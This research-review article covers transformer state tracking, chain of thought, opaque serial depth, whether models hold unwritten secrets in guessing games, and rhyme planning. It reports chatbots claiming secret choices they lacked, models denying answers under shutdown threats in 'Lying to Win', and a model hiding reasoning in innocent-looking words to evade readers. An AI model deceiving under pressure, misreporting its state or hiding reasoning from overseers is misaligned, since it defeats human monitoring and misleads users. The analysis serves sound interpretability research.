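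*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) looked inside models trained or fine-tuned on a similar task and found two methods. One combines neighbouring rearrangements in rounds, as in the theory. The other first checks whether the total rearrangement is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then combines rearrangements in rounds. The paper found no evidence that the models simulated the changes one at a time. These findings are good evidence that models can learn to get around the one-step-per-block limit, at least when their training data contains little besides such tasks. Olmo 3's chance-level results on swaps suggest that models don't reliably learn such a method from ordinary text.

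### Writing the steps out as tokens

If a chain is too long and has no shortcut, the model can write the intermediate results down. Each one then enters the next column at block 1, and the whole height of the grid is available again. Such reasoning tokens are also called a chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 paper works out how much they add, depending on how their number grows with the length n of the input:

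- If the number grows with log n, they add very little. In their 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal sketch a proof that the transformer then stays within TC⁰.
- If it grows in proportion to n, the transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of states, including the cup game.
- If it can grow as any fixed power of n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

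The positive results assume idealised attention in which a position can't attend to itself, and blocks that can normalise a chosen part of their input. The upper limits hold without these assumptions. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related theorem that, with finite-precision numbers, a chain of thought lets a constant-depth transformer solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more blocks. In practice, models can fall well short of this. The frontier models tested on swaps are reasoning models that can write intermediate steps, but their accuracy still dropped to chance on the longest inputs.

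Blank or meaningless tokens don't lengthen the chain of computation, because they don't carry a result back down to the first layer. They give the model more room for parallel work, but Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth network stays in TC⁰ even when the number of blank tokens grows as a power of the input length n.

A sampled token can't carry much information. In Gemma 3 it holds at most 18 bits, while a single value vector in one attention head takes up 4,096. These are storage sizes, and a later block can surely extract less usable information, but the gap is still large. Lower blocks therefore receive information about a previous column's conclusions through a much narrower channel than higher blocks do.

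Whether 18 bits are enough depends on the task. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, which take 7 bits, so one suitable token could record the state. But a rough sense of which of twenty approaches look promising would not fit into one token, and Lunt calls it a "hopeless endeavor" to squeeze all of one's unconscious thinking into a single word. A model can write many tokens, though, and they don't have to contain everything, because its higher blocks can still read the vectors from which each token came.

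Brown-Cohen and colleagues put a number on how much a model can compute between one token and the next. They break the network's operations into elementary ones, such as adding two numbers, and count the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. They call this opaque serial depth. For Gemma 3-4B it is at most

6,036 + 10 · log₂(length),

or 6,206 at the model's maximum length. Doubling the text adds only ten operations to the longest chain. In a recurrent network the chain can grow in proportion to the length of the text, because every move to the right can add another step.

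The figure depends on the assumption that people can read the tokens. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) states that the hidden depth of a standard transformer is proportional to its number of blocks if the chain of thought counts as interpretable and the hidden states do not. If a model encoded private results in innocent-looking words, each word would carry a result that people couldn't read from the top of the network back to the bottom, and the hidden chain could run through any number of forward passes. Some experimental designs also feed vectors back to the bottom of the network without first turning them into tokens.

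### The forum exchange about politics

After Lunt published his post in 2025, several readers objected that the KV cache keeps the earlier vectors available. He replied with an example in which block n detects clear signs of hostility in a text and weaker signs of politics. The block's output has limited room, so it includes the hostility and leaves out the politics. The next token is "Trump", and block n has to compute from scratch whether the text is political, even though it had partly computed this one token earlier. Lunt suggested that in a different architecture, a "brain area" associated with politics might already be slightly active. Another reader answered that block n + 1 can read everything that block n wrote at any earlier position.

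Lunt is right that block n can't read its own earlier output, and that intermediate values inside a feed-forward network are lost unless they affect the output. But the politics disappears in his example only because he supposes that the block left it out of its output. The residual stream consists of continuous numbers, so a block can add a weak sign of politics alongside a strong sign of hostility. Block n + 1 can then read the weak sign at "Trump" and add it to the new evidence, much as with the slightly active area in Lunt's alternative. Training also favors keeping such hints, because they can improve predictions many tokens later.

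Lunt then made a better objection, that the one-way rule makes the network repeat work. Block n at "Trump" may redo work that block n had already done at an earlier token, and blocks n and n + 1 may both need some ability to recognise politics. This is a real drawback, but another reader thought it might be a small one, because a single feed-forward network is shallow and its results are easy to recompute.

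His last argument was that longer texts need deeper networks. If the first token's political judgement is available to the second token only in block n + 1, the second token's updated judgement is available to the third only in block n + 2, and so on. This is correct for the cup game, where each state depends on the one before. It doesn't apply to the politics example, because attention in block n + 1 can read the judgements that block n computed at all earlier positions and average them in one step, so sixty slightly political words need no more blocks than one word does. The required depth would grow with the text only if each judgement depended on the previous one, for example in a dialogue where every remark reverses the meaning of the last.

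## Can a model hold a choice it has not written down?

If a user asks a chatbot to think of a number between 1 and 10 and keep it secret, the chatbot will usually reply that it has one. A transformer's design allows this, since later positions could read a number stored in the cache. Several groups have tested for such a number, and most conclude that there is none. Their results are good evidence against a secret that differs between two games with the same text, but much weaker evidence against one that the prompt and the weights fix in advance.

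### Adding up the yeses

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models with a short game. Each trial began with the request to think of a number and an acknowledgement that the model had done so. One question followed, which asked whether the number was 1, or 2, and so on up to 10. The researchers asked about each number 200 times, starting afresh every time. A player who has a number and answers truthfully must satisfy

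P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1.

This holds even if the player's number varies from game to game. Someone who picks 7 in 60% of games and 3 in the rest will say yes to 7 with probability 0.6 and to 3 with probability 0.4.

Eleven of the 17 models had totals below 0.05, so they answered no to nearly every question. Llama 3.1 8B (0.98), one version of GPT-4o (1.085) and Llama 3.1 405B (1.195) came close to one. The yes answers clustered on 7, the number people tend to pick. Of the five reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.64 and o3-mini 0.205, while the other three were near zero.

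A total near one doesn't show that a model has a number, because a model that said yes at random one time in ten would get the same total. GPT-4o's good result looks like an accident of this kind, because its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3, 2.025 for 1 to 9 and 0.08 for 1 to 20. A total near zero doesn't show that a model lacks a number either, since the formula assumes honest answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models say no because any single guess is usually wrong. This habit could override a stored number when the model answers.

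### Contradicting earlier answers

In a longer game from the same paper, the model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The game stopped early if no object on the researchers' list fitted all the answers so far. GPT-4o lasted about 75 questions on average and answered all 250 in 13.5% of 200 games. GPT-4o mini lasted about 41 questions on average and never reached 250.

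Huang and colleagues argue that a player with an object in mind only has to compare it with the one in the question, so the hundredth answer is no harder than the first. A player without one has to check each new answer against all the earlier ones, which gets harder as the game goes on. They therefore take the model's contradictions as a sign that it had no object in mind.

Their control weakens this argument. When they told GPT-4o the object at every step, it lasted 68 questions on average and finished 21% of games. When they also supplied the correct rankings of the objects, it lasted 88 questions and finished 27.5%. So GPT-4o contradicted itself in nearly three quarters of the games in which its text contained both the object and the rankings. A missing object can't explain those failures, and their cause probably affected the original games too.

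A third experiment uses a magic trick. The model thinks of four numbers, and the user leads it through a series of moves and removals. The steps guarantee that the last remaining number equals one the model set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B was right in 26% of 150 trials, and most other models were right in less than 6%. DeepSeek-R1, which could reason in writing, was right every time. The trick requires the model to track a changing sequence as well as remember its numbers.

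Huang and colleagues conclude that language models don't commit to a number when they say they have thought of one, and instead work out a plausible reply to each question as it comes. They attribute this to a fundamental gap in the architecture. The experiments don't support that explanation, because they can at most show that these models didn't use the cache to hold a number.

### A host without a secret

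In Bulls-and-Cows, one player picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits and scores the other player's guesses. A plus counts digits in the right place, and a minus counts digits that belong elsewhere in the number. If the number is 73685, the guess 73210 scores +2 and the guess 37210 scores −2. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) uses this game because there are only 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 27,216 possible numbers, so a computer can check after every answer which are still possible.

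Two simulated hosts played a number-guessing game without having a number. One gave each guess a plausible score and ignored all earlier turns. By the fifth turn, 79% of its games contained a contradiction, and by the seventh all of them did. The other took the earlier turns into account 95% of the time and still contradicted itself in 12% of games.

On 26 November 2026, the researchers played five games against ChatGPT Voice, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-Live speech model. Each time, it said it had picked a number. It contradicted itself in every game, with the first contradiction coming between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but it scored that guess +2. At the end, ChatGPT named a number in four games and said in the fifth that it had forgotten. None of the four numbers fitted its answers, and one contradicted all eight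 answers in its game.

Five spoken games in Turkish on one account are a small sample. Comparing five digits without writing anything down is also error-prone, so a host that had chosen a number could still make some mistakes. But it is hard to believe that the host had chosen a number that disagrees with every answer it gave.

The most useful result in the paper concerns a host that never makes a mistake and, before each answer, picks at random a number that fits all its earlier answers, scores the guess against it, and then forgets it. Kocakir and Ugurdag show that this host's games have exactly the same probabilities as those of an honest host that picks a number at random before the first guess. To the guesser, the honest host's number is equally likely to be any that still fits, so it makes no difference whether the host draws it once at the start or again before each answer. In simulations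 of 300 games per host, the guesser needed an average of 5.92 guesses against both.

A flawless game therefore can't show that a model has a secret, and neither can a benchmark that only checks for contradictions. In a task from *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a model picks a secret word, answers questions about it and loses at its first inconsistent reply. A model that kept no word in memory between questions could still win if its replies were consistent with one another.

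Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds make a similar point with the game of 20 Questions in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). As Kocakir and Ugurdag summarise it, a chatbot is better described as a superposition of characters than as one character that has made a choice. Each character has a different object in mind, and every answer eliminates some of the characters.

Pretraining gives some reason to expect that a model will not hold a choice it has not written down. When someone in a training document writes that they have thought of a number, the text does not yet show which one. A model that committed to 7 would incur a high loss whenever the writer later revealed a 4. It does better by giving each number a probability that matches how often people choose it. Later stages of training could change this, but only if they reward the model for keeping to an unwritten choice.

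### The impossibility theorem

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, offer a proof that a chatbot can't host such games properly. They consider an agent whose replies depend only on the public conversation. If H is the conversation before round t and x is the player's latest message, the agent draws its reply y from a distribution

y ~ π( · | H, x).

The rules of the game fix the correct reply R(s, H, x) for every secret s. The agent is consistent if its replies in every round are correct for one fixed secret s. It keeps the secret open if, until the rules settle the matter, at least one other secret also fits the conversation. According to the theorem, no agent of this kind can guarantee both properties.

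A game of Hangman illustrates the proof. Suppose an agent is hosting, the player has guessed N, E and T, and the board shows three blanks followed by "net". Both "planet" and "magnet" fit. The player now guesses P. If the secret is "planet", the agent must fill in the first blank, and if it is "magnet", the agent must count a miss. But the conversation so far is the same in both cases, so the agent draws its reply from the same distribution. That distribution can't guarantee the correct reply in both cases, so even an agent that chooses at random will sometimes reply wrongly for at least one of the two secrets.

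The argument applies to transformers with a KV cache, because the text and the weights determine the cache. If the conversations in two games are identical up to some point, the host cannot have "planet" in mind in one and "magnet" in the other at that point.

The theorem as worded claims more than this, but a host model that always picks "planet" is a counterexample. Its replies depend only on the public conversation and are correct in every round for one fixed secret, even though other words also fit the board until late in the game. This host therefore has both properties. The proof doesn't cover this host because it assumes that either "planet" or "magnet" could be the secret behind the same conversation, and this host never picks "magnet". The proof establishes only that an agent can't be consistent with every secret that the conversation leaves open.

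The secret word could vary from game to game if the network computed it from details of the text. The program samples the model's opening reply, so one game might begin with "Great, I have a word" and another with "Sure, let's play", and the network could compute a different word from each. A player who couldn't run the network would then have no way to work out the word. The theorem doesn't exclude such a host, but only experiments can show whether training produces one.

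### Forking the conversation

To test real models, Baldelli and colleagues let a game run for four turns and then made several copies of it. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was one of five candidate words. All five fitted the game so far, and one was the revealed word. To pass, a model had to say yes to the revealed word and no to the rest. They ran 50 games for each of four open models, both in Hangman and in a medical exercise where the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. The models passed 2% to 12% of the Hangman games and 2% to 26% of the medical ones.

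GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-OSS 20B failed differently in Hangman. The 120B model often said yes to several words, while the 20B model tended to deny every candidate. Saying yes to several words is good evidence that no single word determines the answers. Denying all of them is weaker evidence, because a model can deny a choice that it has written down. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) used a similar fork, but its models had to state the selected object in a separate field at every turn. Without any threat, no model denied all the candidates. When the prompt warned that the model would be shut down if it lost, Qwen-3-235B denied them all in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%.

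The four models in the Hangman study can reason in writing before they answer, and the researchers deleted this reasoning after each turn, as many chat services do. A model may well have written its word there. After the deletion, the software has to recompute the cache for everything that followed the reasoning, which removes any trace of the word from those entries too. These games therefore show what happens when a written choice is deleted, and are weaker evidence of whether a model can hold a choice it never wrote. When the researchers kept the reasoning, the pass rate in Hangman rose to between 82% and 98%.

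Baldelli and colleagues also played the game manually against three commercial chatbots on 25 November 2025. Gemini 3's displayed reasoning summaries show the effect of the deletion. On the first turn, it chose "galaxy" and drew six blanks. When the player asked whether the word contained an A, it chose "jungle" in its new reasoning and answered no. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played as if they had chosen a word. When the player asked them to be honest, all three chatbots admitted that they had no stored word. But the question strongly suggested that answer, so it is poor evidence about what the activations contained.

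ChatGPT Voice is the most recent system in any of these studies, and none of them covers the strongest text models of late 2026. The game may also be becoming less useful as a test, because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning in the context can write its secret there, even if the player can't see it. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, newer Claude models keep this reasoning by default, and OpenAI offers developers a similar option.

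### Asking afterwards

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tracked a model's secret choice throughout a guessing game. They had the model choose one of ten numbers or objects and answer yes/no questions about it. After every turn, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which option it had chosen. The reported choice changed at least once in nearly every dialogue. GPT-4o changed its reported number on 43% of turns, even at temperature 0, which always selects the most probable token. The researchers interpret this as drift in the model's internal belief.

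Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the belief may never have existed. He uses "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice was already there. Suppose a program runs the same game many times at temperature 0 and samples at random only when the model has to reveal its number. The reports may range from 1 to 10, but until that last reply every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state. The differences must have come from the final draw, since the runs can't have held different secret numbers.

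He tested this on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model saw ten numbered options and was told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later which option they had chosen, the models spread their answers over all ten. In a second version, the hidden instructions named option 8 as the secret choice, and the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. In a third, the program sampled a choice from the model and added it to the text, and later answers agreed with it about 99% of the time. The models showed the drift that Luo and colleagues had observed, but it almost vanished when the text contained a choice.

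These models can clearly keep a secret once it is in their text. The results also support a somewhat broader conclusion than Shkolnikov's main argument, which only excludes choices that differ between identical runs. If "secretly choose one" had led the network to store option 3 firmly, the later question should have produced that option nearly every time, much as it did when the choice was written down. By the same reasoning, the drift that Luo and colleagues found is evidence against a stable choice that the model could report, though it doesn't prove that a belief changed. A choice could still be present in a weak form, or in a form that the question doesn't elicit. Shkolnikov scored the models' output probabilities and did not look for a choice in their activations.

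### A choice that the prompt has already fixed

Kocakir and Ugurdag write that if a model decides on a number without writing it as tokens, the decision "leaves no trace anywhere in the hardware". This is correct if deciding means making a random draw, because the only random draws are of tokens. But a network can also compute a number. For example, a model might compute a 7 every time it is asked to think of a number. That 7 would be in the cache before the first question, and later answers could depend on it.

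One result from Huang and colleagues might be a case of this. They repeated the ten-number game with GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.1, where the program takes the most probable token unless two are close in probability. The model said yes to 7 in 89.5% of trials, to 6 in 8.5%, to 8 in 0.5% and to no other number, so the rates added up to 98.5%. This is close to what one would expect from a player who always thinks of 7 and occasionally slips.

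We would also expect this result from a model with nothing in mind. When asked about 7, the network could work out on the spot that people usually pick it, and say yes, just as it could work out that 3 is an unlikely choice, and say no. Both explanations trace the answer to the prompt and the weights, and both predict the same answer in every trial. They differ only in whether the 7 was stored before the question. The totals of more than two for some other ranges favour the explanation without a stored number, because a single stored number would not produce them unless the model often answered wrongly.

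The trials can't have been exact repeats, because the scores for yes and no must have varied between them. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the odds of yes against no to the tenth power. At temperature 1, GPT-4o said yes to 6 in 20% of trials, odds of 1 to 4. At 0.1, this should have fallen to about one trial in a million, but the actual rate was 8.5%. The variation could have come from rounding differences on OpenAI's servers or from small differences in the wording of the acknowledgement. If the wording differed, even a stored number might have varied from trial to trial without breaking any rule.

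### The experiment that would decide it

An experimenter can't tell from the answers alone whether the network stored a 7 or worked it out when asked. To find out, they would have to look at the activations before the question arrives and then change them, which is possible with an open model.

1. Write several hundred versions of the request, with different wording and different ranges. Keep the ones after which the model reliably says yes to a single number, and make sure that this number isn't always the same. Repeating one prompt would not be enough, because it gives the same activations every time and there would be nothing to compare.
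2. Record the activations at the end of the acknowledgement, and train a probe (a simple classifier) to predict from them which number the model will later confirm.
3. In the cache entries from before the question, replace the part that represents 7 with the part that represents 4, and leave the text alone. If the model was relying on a stored number, it should now confirm 4 and deny 7. It should also say that its number is even and smaller than 5, and reveal a 4 at the end. If it works out its answers from the question, the change should make little difference.
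4. In a separate run, remove the 7 without putting anything in its place. This control is necessary because the third step might plant a choice in a model that had none.

The second step isn't enough without the others. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* makes the general point that a probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Here, a probe could succeed just by detecting the wording of the request, and the model might not work out its answer from that wording until later.

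No study of these games has run this experiment. Most tested models by examining their answers, and Marioriyad and colleagues leave the link to activations for future work. Some related experiments cover parts of this one.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked Qwen3-4B whether the sum of four numbers was even and had it write several lines before answering. At every token, they compared the probabilities of the possible answers. The model's preference settled on its eventual answer an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared, and a linear readout could recover the preference from the activations. This held for wrong answers as well as right ones. Altering the activations shifted the preference but did not reliably change the final answer. The model had therefore arrived at an answer before writing it, but the evidence that the stored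 preference controlled the outcome is weak. Unlike the number game, the task also has only one correct answer, so the model has nothing to choose.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines models that were each fine-tuned to have a hidden concept. In some settings, linear probes identified the concept almost perfectly from the activations, even where the model's own output head did not rank the word highly. A secret that comes from the weights can therefore be clearly detectable in the activations without appearing in the text. But each model had only one concept, so the probes may partly have been detecting differences between the models rather than the concepts themselves. The concepts also came from training, whereas in the number game the model would have to choose a number when asked.

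Anthropic has found that a small part of Claude's activations, which it calls the J-space, holds concepts the model is ready to put into words. When asked what it is thinking about, Claude reports concepts from this space. A number could presumably appear there too. To count as a choice in the game, the number would have to be there before the player's first question and still determine the answers several questions later.

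## Do models prepare for words they have not yet reached?

To finish a rhyming couplet, a language model has to end the second line with a word that makes sense and rhymes with the end of the first. It could write the line word by word and look for a rhyme at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it. The rhyme has to appear within a few tokens, so an experimenter can change the activations at the end of the first line, leave the text alone, and see which rhyme the model writes. Several groups have done this since 2025, and all of them could change the rhyme, but they disagree about how much an upcoming rhyme affects the words before it.

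### How training can reward preparation

Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the total penalty. The gradient is the list of these effects. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, split it into parts by imagining that every position has its own copy of the weights. If θᵢ is the copy at position i and ℓⱼ is the penalty for the prediction at position j, then

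gradient = the sum of ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ over all pairs with i ≤ j.

A text of 64 tokens has 64 pairs with i = j, which reward computation that helps predict the next token, and 2,016 pairs with i < j, which reward computation that helps with predictions at later positions.

The later penalties reach earlier positions through attention. If "it" gives "chicken" an attention weight of 0.6, as in the earlier example, a change in the value at "chicken" changes the result at "it" by 0.6 times as much. Training sends the error signal back in the same proportion, first to the value at "chicken" and then to the weights that produced it. Some of the signal also goes through the key, which affects how much attention later positions give "chicken". If the attention weight is close to zero, almost none of the signal reaches "chicken" by either route.

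Sometimes the penalty for mispredicting the very next word is enough to make a model look ahead. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* gives the example of a model answering "An astronomer" when asked what to call someone who studies the stars. To predict "An" rather than "A", the model must already have worked out the word that follows.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Two hypotheses could explain why a vector at position 10 is useful at position 50. The pre-caching hypothesis, from Wu and colleagues, is that the model computes the vector because it will help later, even if it doesn't help predict token 11. The breadcrumbs hypothesis is that the model computes only what helps predict token 11, and this happens to help at position 50 as well. For example, the fact that a story is about a dog helps predict many of its words, so a model would represent it early even if it weren't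 preparing for later ones.

The researchers used myopic training to separate the two. A myopic model can still read earlier positions, but its training blocks the part of the gradient that runs from later penalties to earlier vectors. Any information in the earlier vectors that helps at later positions must therefore be breadcrumbs.

They first tried an artificial task in which preparation helps. At each position, a small transformer with two blocks received a random number x and usually had to output the same number. With probability p, it instead had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines in one step is hard, but the model can easily compute one at each position and add them up when needed. With p = 0.3, the normally trained model had an error of 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic one and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. Probes found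 the sines in the normal model's activations. It learned to store them even with p = 0.01, when about 90% of them are never needed.

On ordinary text, pre-caching made much less difference. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an OpenAI design with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The average penalty was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, so pre-caching raised the typical probability of the right token by about 13%. A model given only the current token scored 5.33, so using earlier text improved the normal model's score by 2.05 points and the myopic model's by 1.93. Preparing for later tokens also did little harm to the normal model's prediction of the next one. A network that used the normal model's earlier vectors but was trained to predict only the immediate next token scored 3.26, an improvement of 0.02.

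In Pythia, a family of open models, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But these models started from normally trained versions, so part of the gap may reflect how much the myopic training had to undo.

Rofin and colleagues report a much larger gap for tiny models trained on children's stories, with penalties of 2.53 and 3.29. They also blocked more of the gradient, which probably explains much of the difference. In the 2024 experiments, penalties at later positions could still train the matrices that turn earlier vectors into keys and values. In Rofin and colleagues' experiments they could not, so the models had little chance to learn how to make earlier information readable. Probes recovered parts of speech about equally well from both kinds of model, so simple grammar needed no pre-caching even under these conditions.

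### The rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published the best-known case of planning. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out how, they trained a second network to break the model's activations into features, which are directions that each stand for a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

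When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model became much more likely to end the line with "habit", and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed, which suggests that "rabbit" had helped produce the phrase "like a starving". The researchers also inserted words unrelated to the poem, such as "green". Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. The change worked only when made at the line break.

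They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the method may have missed some of the features. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, add that the evidence comes from a few examples in a closed model, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments. Their study and two others have since looked for planning in open models.

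### Forward and backward planning

Maar and colleagues divide planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model represents a later word, or a property such as its rhyme, at an earlier position. In backward planning, it uses this representation to choose the words in between. For the planning to succeed, the representation has to help cause the later word, and the words in between have to make that word more likely.

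Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, also insist on causal evidence. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the model wouldn't need a plan to write them. Forward planning can also occur without the planned word influencing the words before it. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" and use it two tokens later. "Austin" doesn't influence the "is" in between, because any capital would call for "is".

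The choice between "a" and "an" is a simple test of backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the best continuation is "an accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". At the word "is", the larger models had active features for "accountant". Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. In models that had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely. The same changes did almost nothing in sentences that called for "a", which is the more common article and the models' default.

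Smaller models could sometimes work out the answer but didn't use it in time to choose the right word before it. In a similar task with "is" and "are", some could do the subtraction but wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

Maar and colleagues tested how models choose between "a" and "an", using 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They steered each model towards a different answer by adding a vector to its activations at the end of the question. In every model, steering towards an answer like "heart" instead of "eye" shifted the article from "an" to "a". The answer itself changed less reliably, particularly when the question strongly suggested the original one.

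A model might choose the verb or article independently of the noun and then pick a noun to fit it. One small experiment tested this on Gemma 3 27B with a question about seven keys, four of them lost. The model normally answered that there "are 3" left. With steering at the question mark, it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers added "is" to the text instead, it never wrote "1", so the steering must have affected the planned answer directly rather than through the verb alone. This prompt was unusually responsive to steering. Across the test questions, the number changed in at most 9% of cases.

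### Does the rhyme shape the line before it?

In couplets, the rhyming word is several tokens away, and the studies disagree. Maar and colleagues built steering vectors for ten groups of rhymes. To change "-ing" to "-ight", for example, they took the average activation at the end of lines that rhyme with "light", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "king", and multiplied the result by 1.5. They added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct one. Gemma 2 9B had ended a couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but after steering it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

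To test for backward planning, they gave the model only the second line, with its last word removed, and asked it to supply the missing word. If the model had written towards a rhyme, the remaining words should favour that rhyme even when nothing shows that the line comes from a poem. All 23 models supplied the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering favoured the new rhyme about as strongly.

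Hanna and Ameisen concluded instead that Qwen-3 models planned forward. They had the models complete 985 couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. They then intervened at the end of the first line, weakening the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for another. This produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, or up to 60% counting matching vowels as rhymes.

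The test of backward planning compared the original line with the line the model wrote under steering, after removing the last word from each. With steering still on, the model was equally likely to finish either line with the new rhyme. It didn't seem to have prepared for that rhyme any better in the steered line than in the original, which it had written for a different rhyme.

Both studies included Qwen3 models, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement, but the tests measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in place and the steering on, which gave the model a strong cue for the new rhyme whichever second line it was reading. A weak hint in that line's wording might have made no visible difference. Maar and colleagues removed these cues, so even a weak hint could show up. Their test may also detect hints unrelated to planning. A first line about the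 night could lead to a second line about the moon, and "light" would then be a likely ending even if the model had not planned it.

The interventions also differed. Hanna and Ameisen selected rhyme features by a rule that missed many of them, while a steering vector captures any average difference between two groups of lines. Their intervention may therefore have changed the plan only partially, which would have a weaker effect on the wording.

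Evidence from inside the models suggests that a rhyme mainly affects the last few words of the second line. Qwen-3 usually starts that line with little planning. Near the end, features that mark an approaching line ending make it attend to the end of the first line, where the rhyme is. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads read the rhyme throughout the second line, but they make a large difference only at some positions, usually late ones. In four examples, copying only these two heads' steered outputs into an unsteered run reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect on the next words. Hanna and Ameisen also found features in the larger Qwen-3 models that can produce a whole phrase, such as "in the night", to reach a particular word. These models thus seem to plan backward, but over a phrase more often than a whole line.

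One reason may be that pretraining rewards planning only weakly. If the model fails to predict "an" in training, the program supplies "an" anyway (a practice called teacher forcing), so the model can still predict "accountant" easily. When a model writes its own text, a badly chosen word stays in the text and may spoil the ending. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output could therefore create more pressure to plan. Maar and colleagues did find stronger signs of planning in chat-tuned models than in their base models.

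### Is the rhyme planned or looked up?

Steering at the last word of the first line may not show forward planning, because it may only change how the model represents a word it has already processed. If the representation of "fright" becomes more like that of "fear", the model can retrieve the wrong sound from it when producing the rhyme, without any planning in advance. The line break is a better place to test because its token has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must come from further computation.

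Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined both places in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They first trained probes to predict the word that would end the second line, on average about eight tokens after the line break. The probes did much better with activations from the last word of the first line or the line break than with later ones. The line break's advantage over the first word of the second line grew with model size. In Gemma 3, it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. The Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters showed no clear advantage, but the largest model in each family did.

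They then used activation patching, the kind of swap that produced "Canberra" in the earlier experiment. For example, the model read a line ending in "fright", but they replaced the vectors at one position with those from a run in which the line ended in "fear". If those vectors determined the rhyme, the second line should rhyme with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they replaced the vectors in every block at once.

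| Model | Vectors replaced at the last word | Vectors replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break for its rhyme. The other models had rhyme information there, but it made almost no difference to what they wrote because they took the rhyme from the rhyme word. In Gemma 3 27B, the last word determined the rhyme in the lower blocks, and the line break determined it from about block 30 of 62. Five attention heads did most of the copying from the last word to the line break. Passing only the other run's rhyme through these heads changed the rhyme in 57% of cases, compared with 63% for replacing the whole vector at the most effective block.

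These percentages are rough because they come from five pairs of first lines, with 20 samples for each. But steering with a larger set of lines gave the same pattern. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test, also used the line break. Gemma has a feature for words that rhyme with "night", which is active at such a word and again at the line break after it. The feature is inactive after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B does not respond specially to the line break.

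A rhyme sound is also less specific than a word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between the rhyming words "night" and "light", the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The Anthropic team could insert particular words into Claude 3.5 Haiku more reliably. The strongest evidence for a planned word therefore comes from a closed model, while the open models provide better evidence for planned sounds.

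### Looking ahead in ordinary text

Outside poetry, models carry much less information about distant words. Ma and Rui trained similar probes on general text to predict the token one or more places ahead. Accuracy fell with every step, and at eight tokens it was no better than guessing from token frequency, although probes at the same distance did well on rhymes. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports a similar drop with distance in a task where models generate random samples. Future tokens there became easier to predict as the context grew, to almost perfect accuracy for one model. This need not mean that the model planned more, since its output may have become more regular, like the sequence of even numbers.

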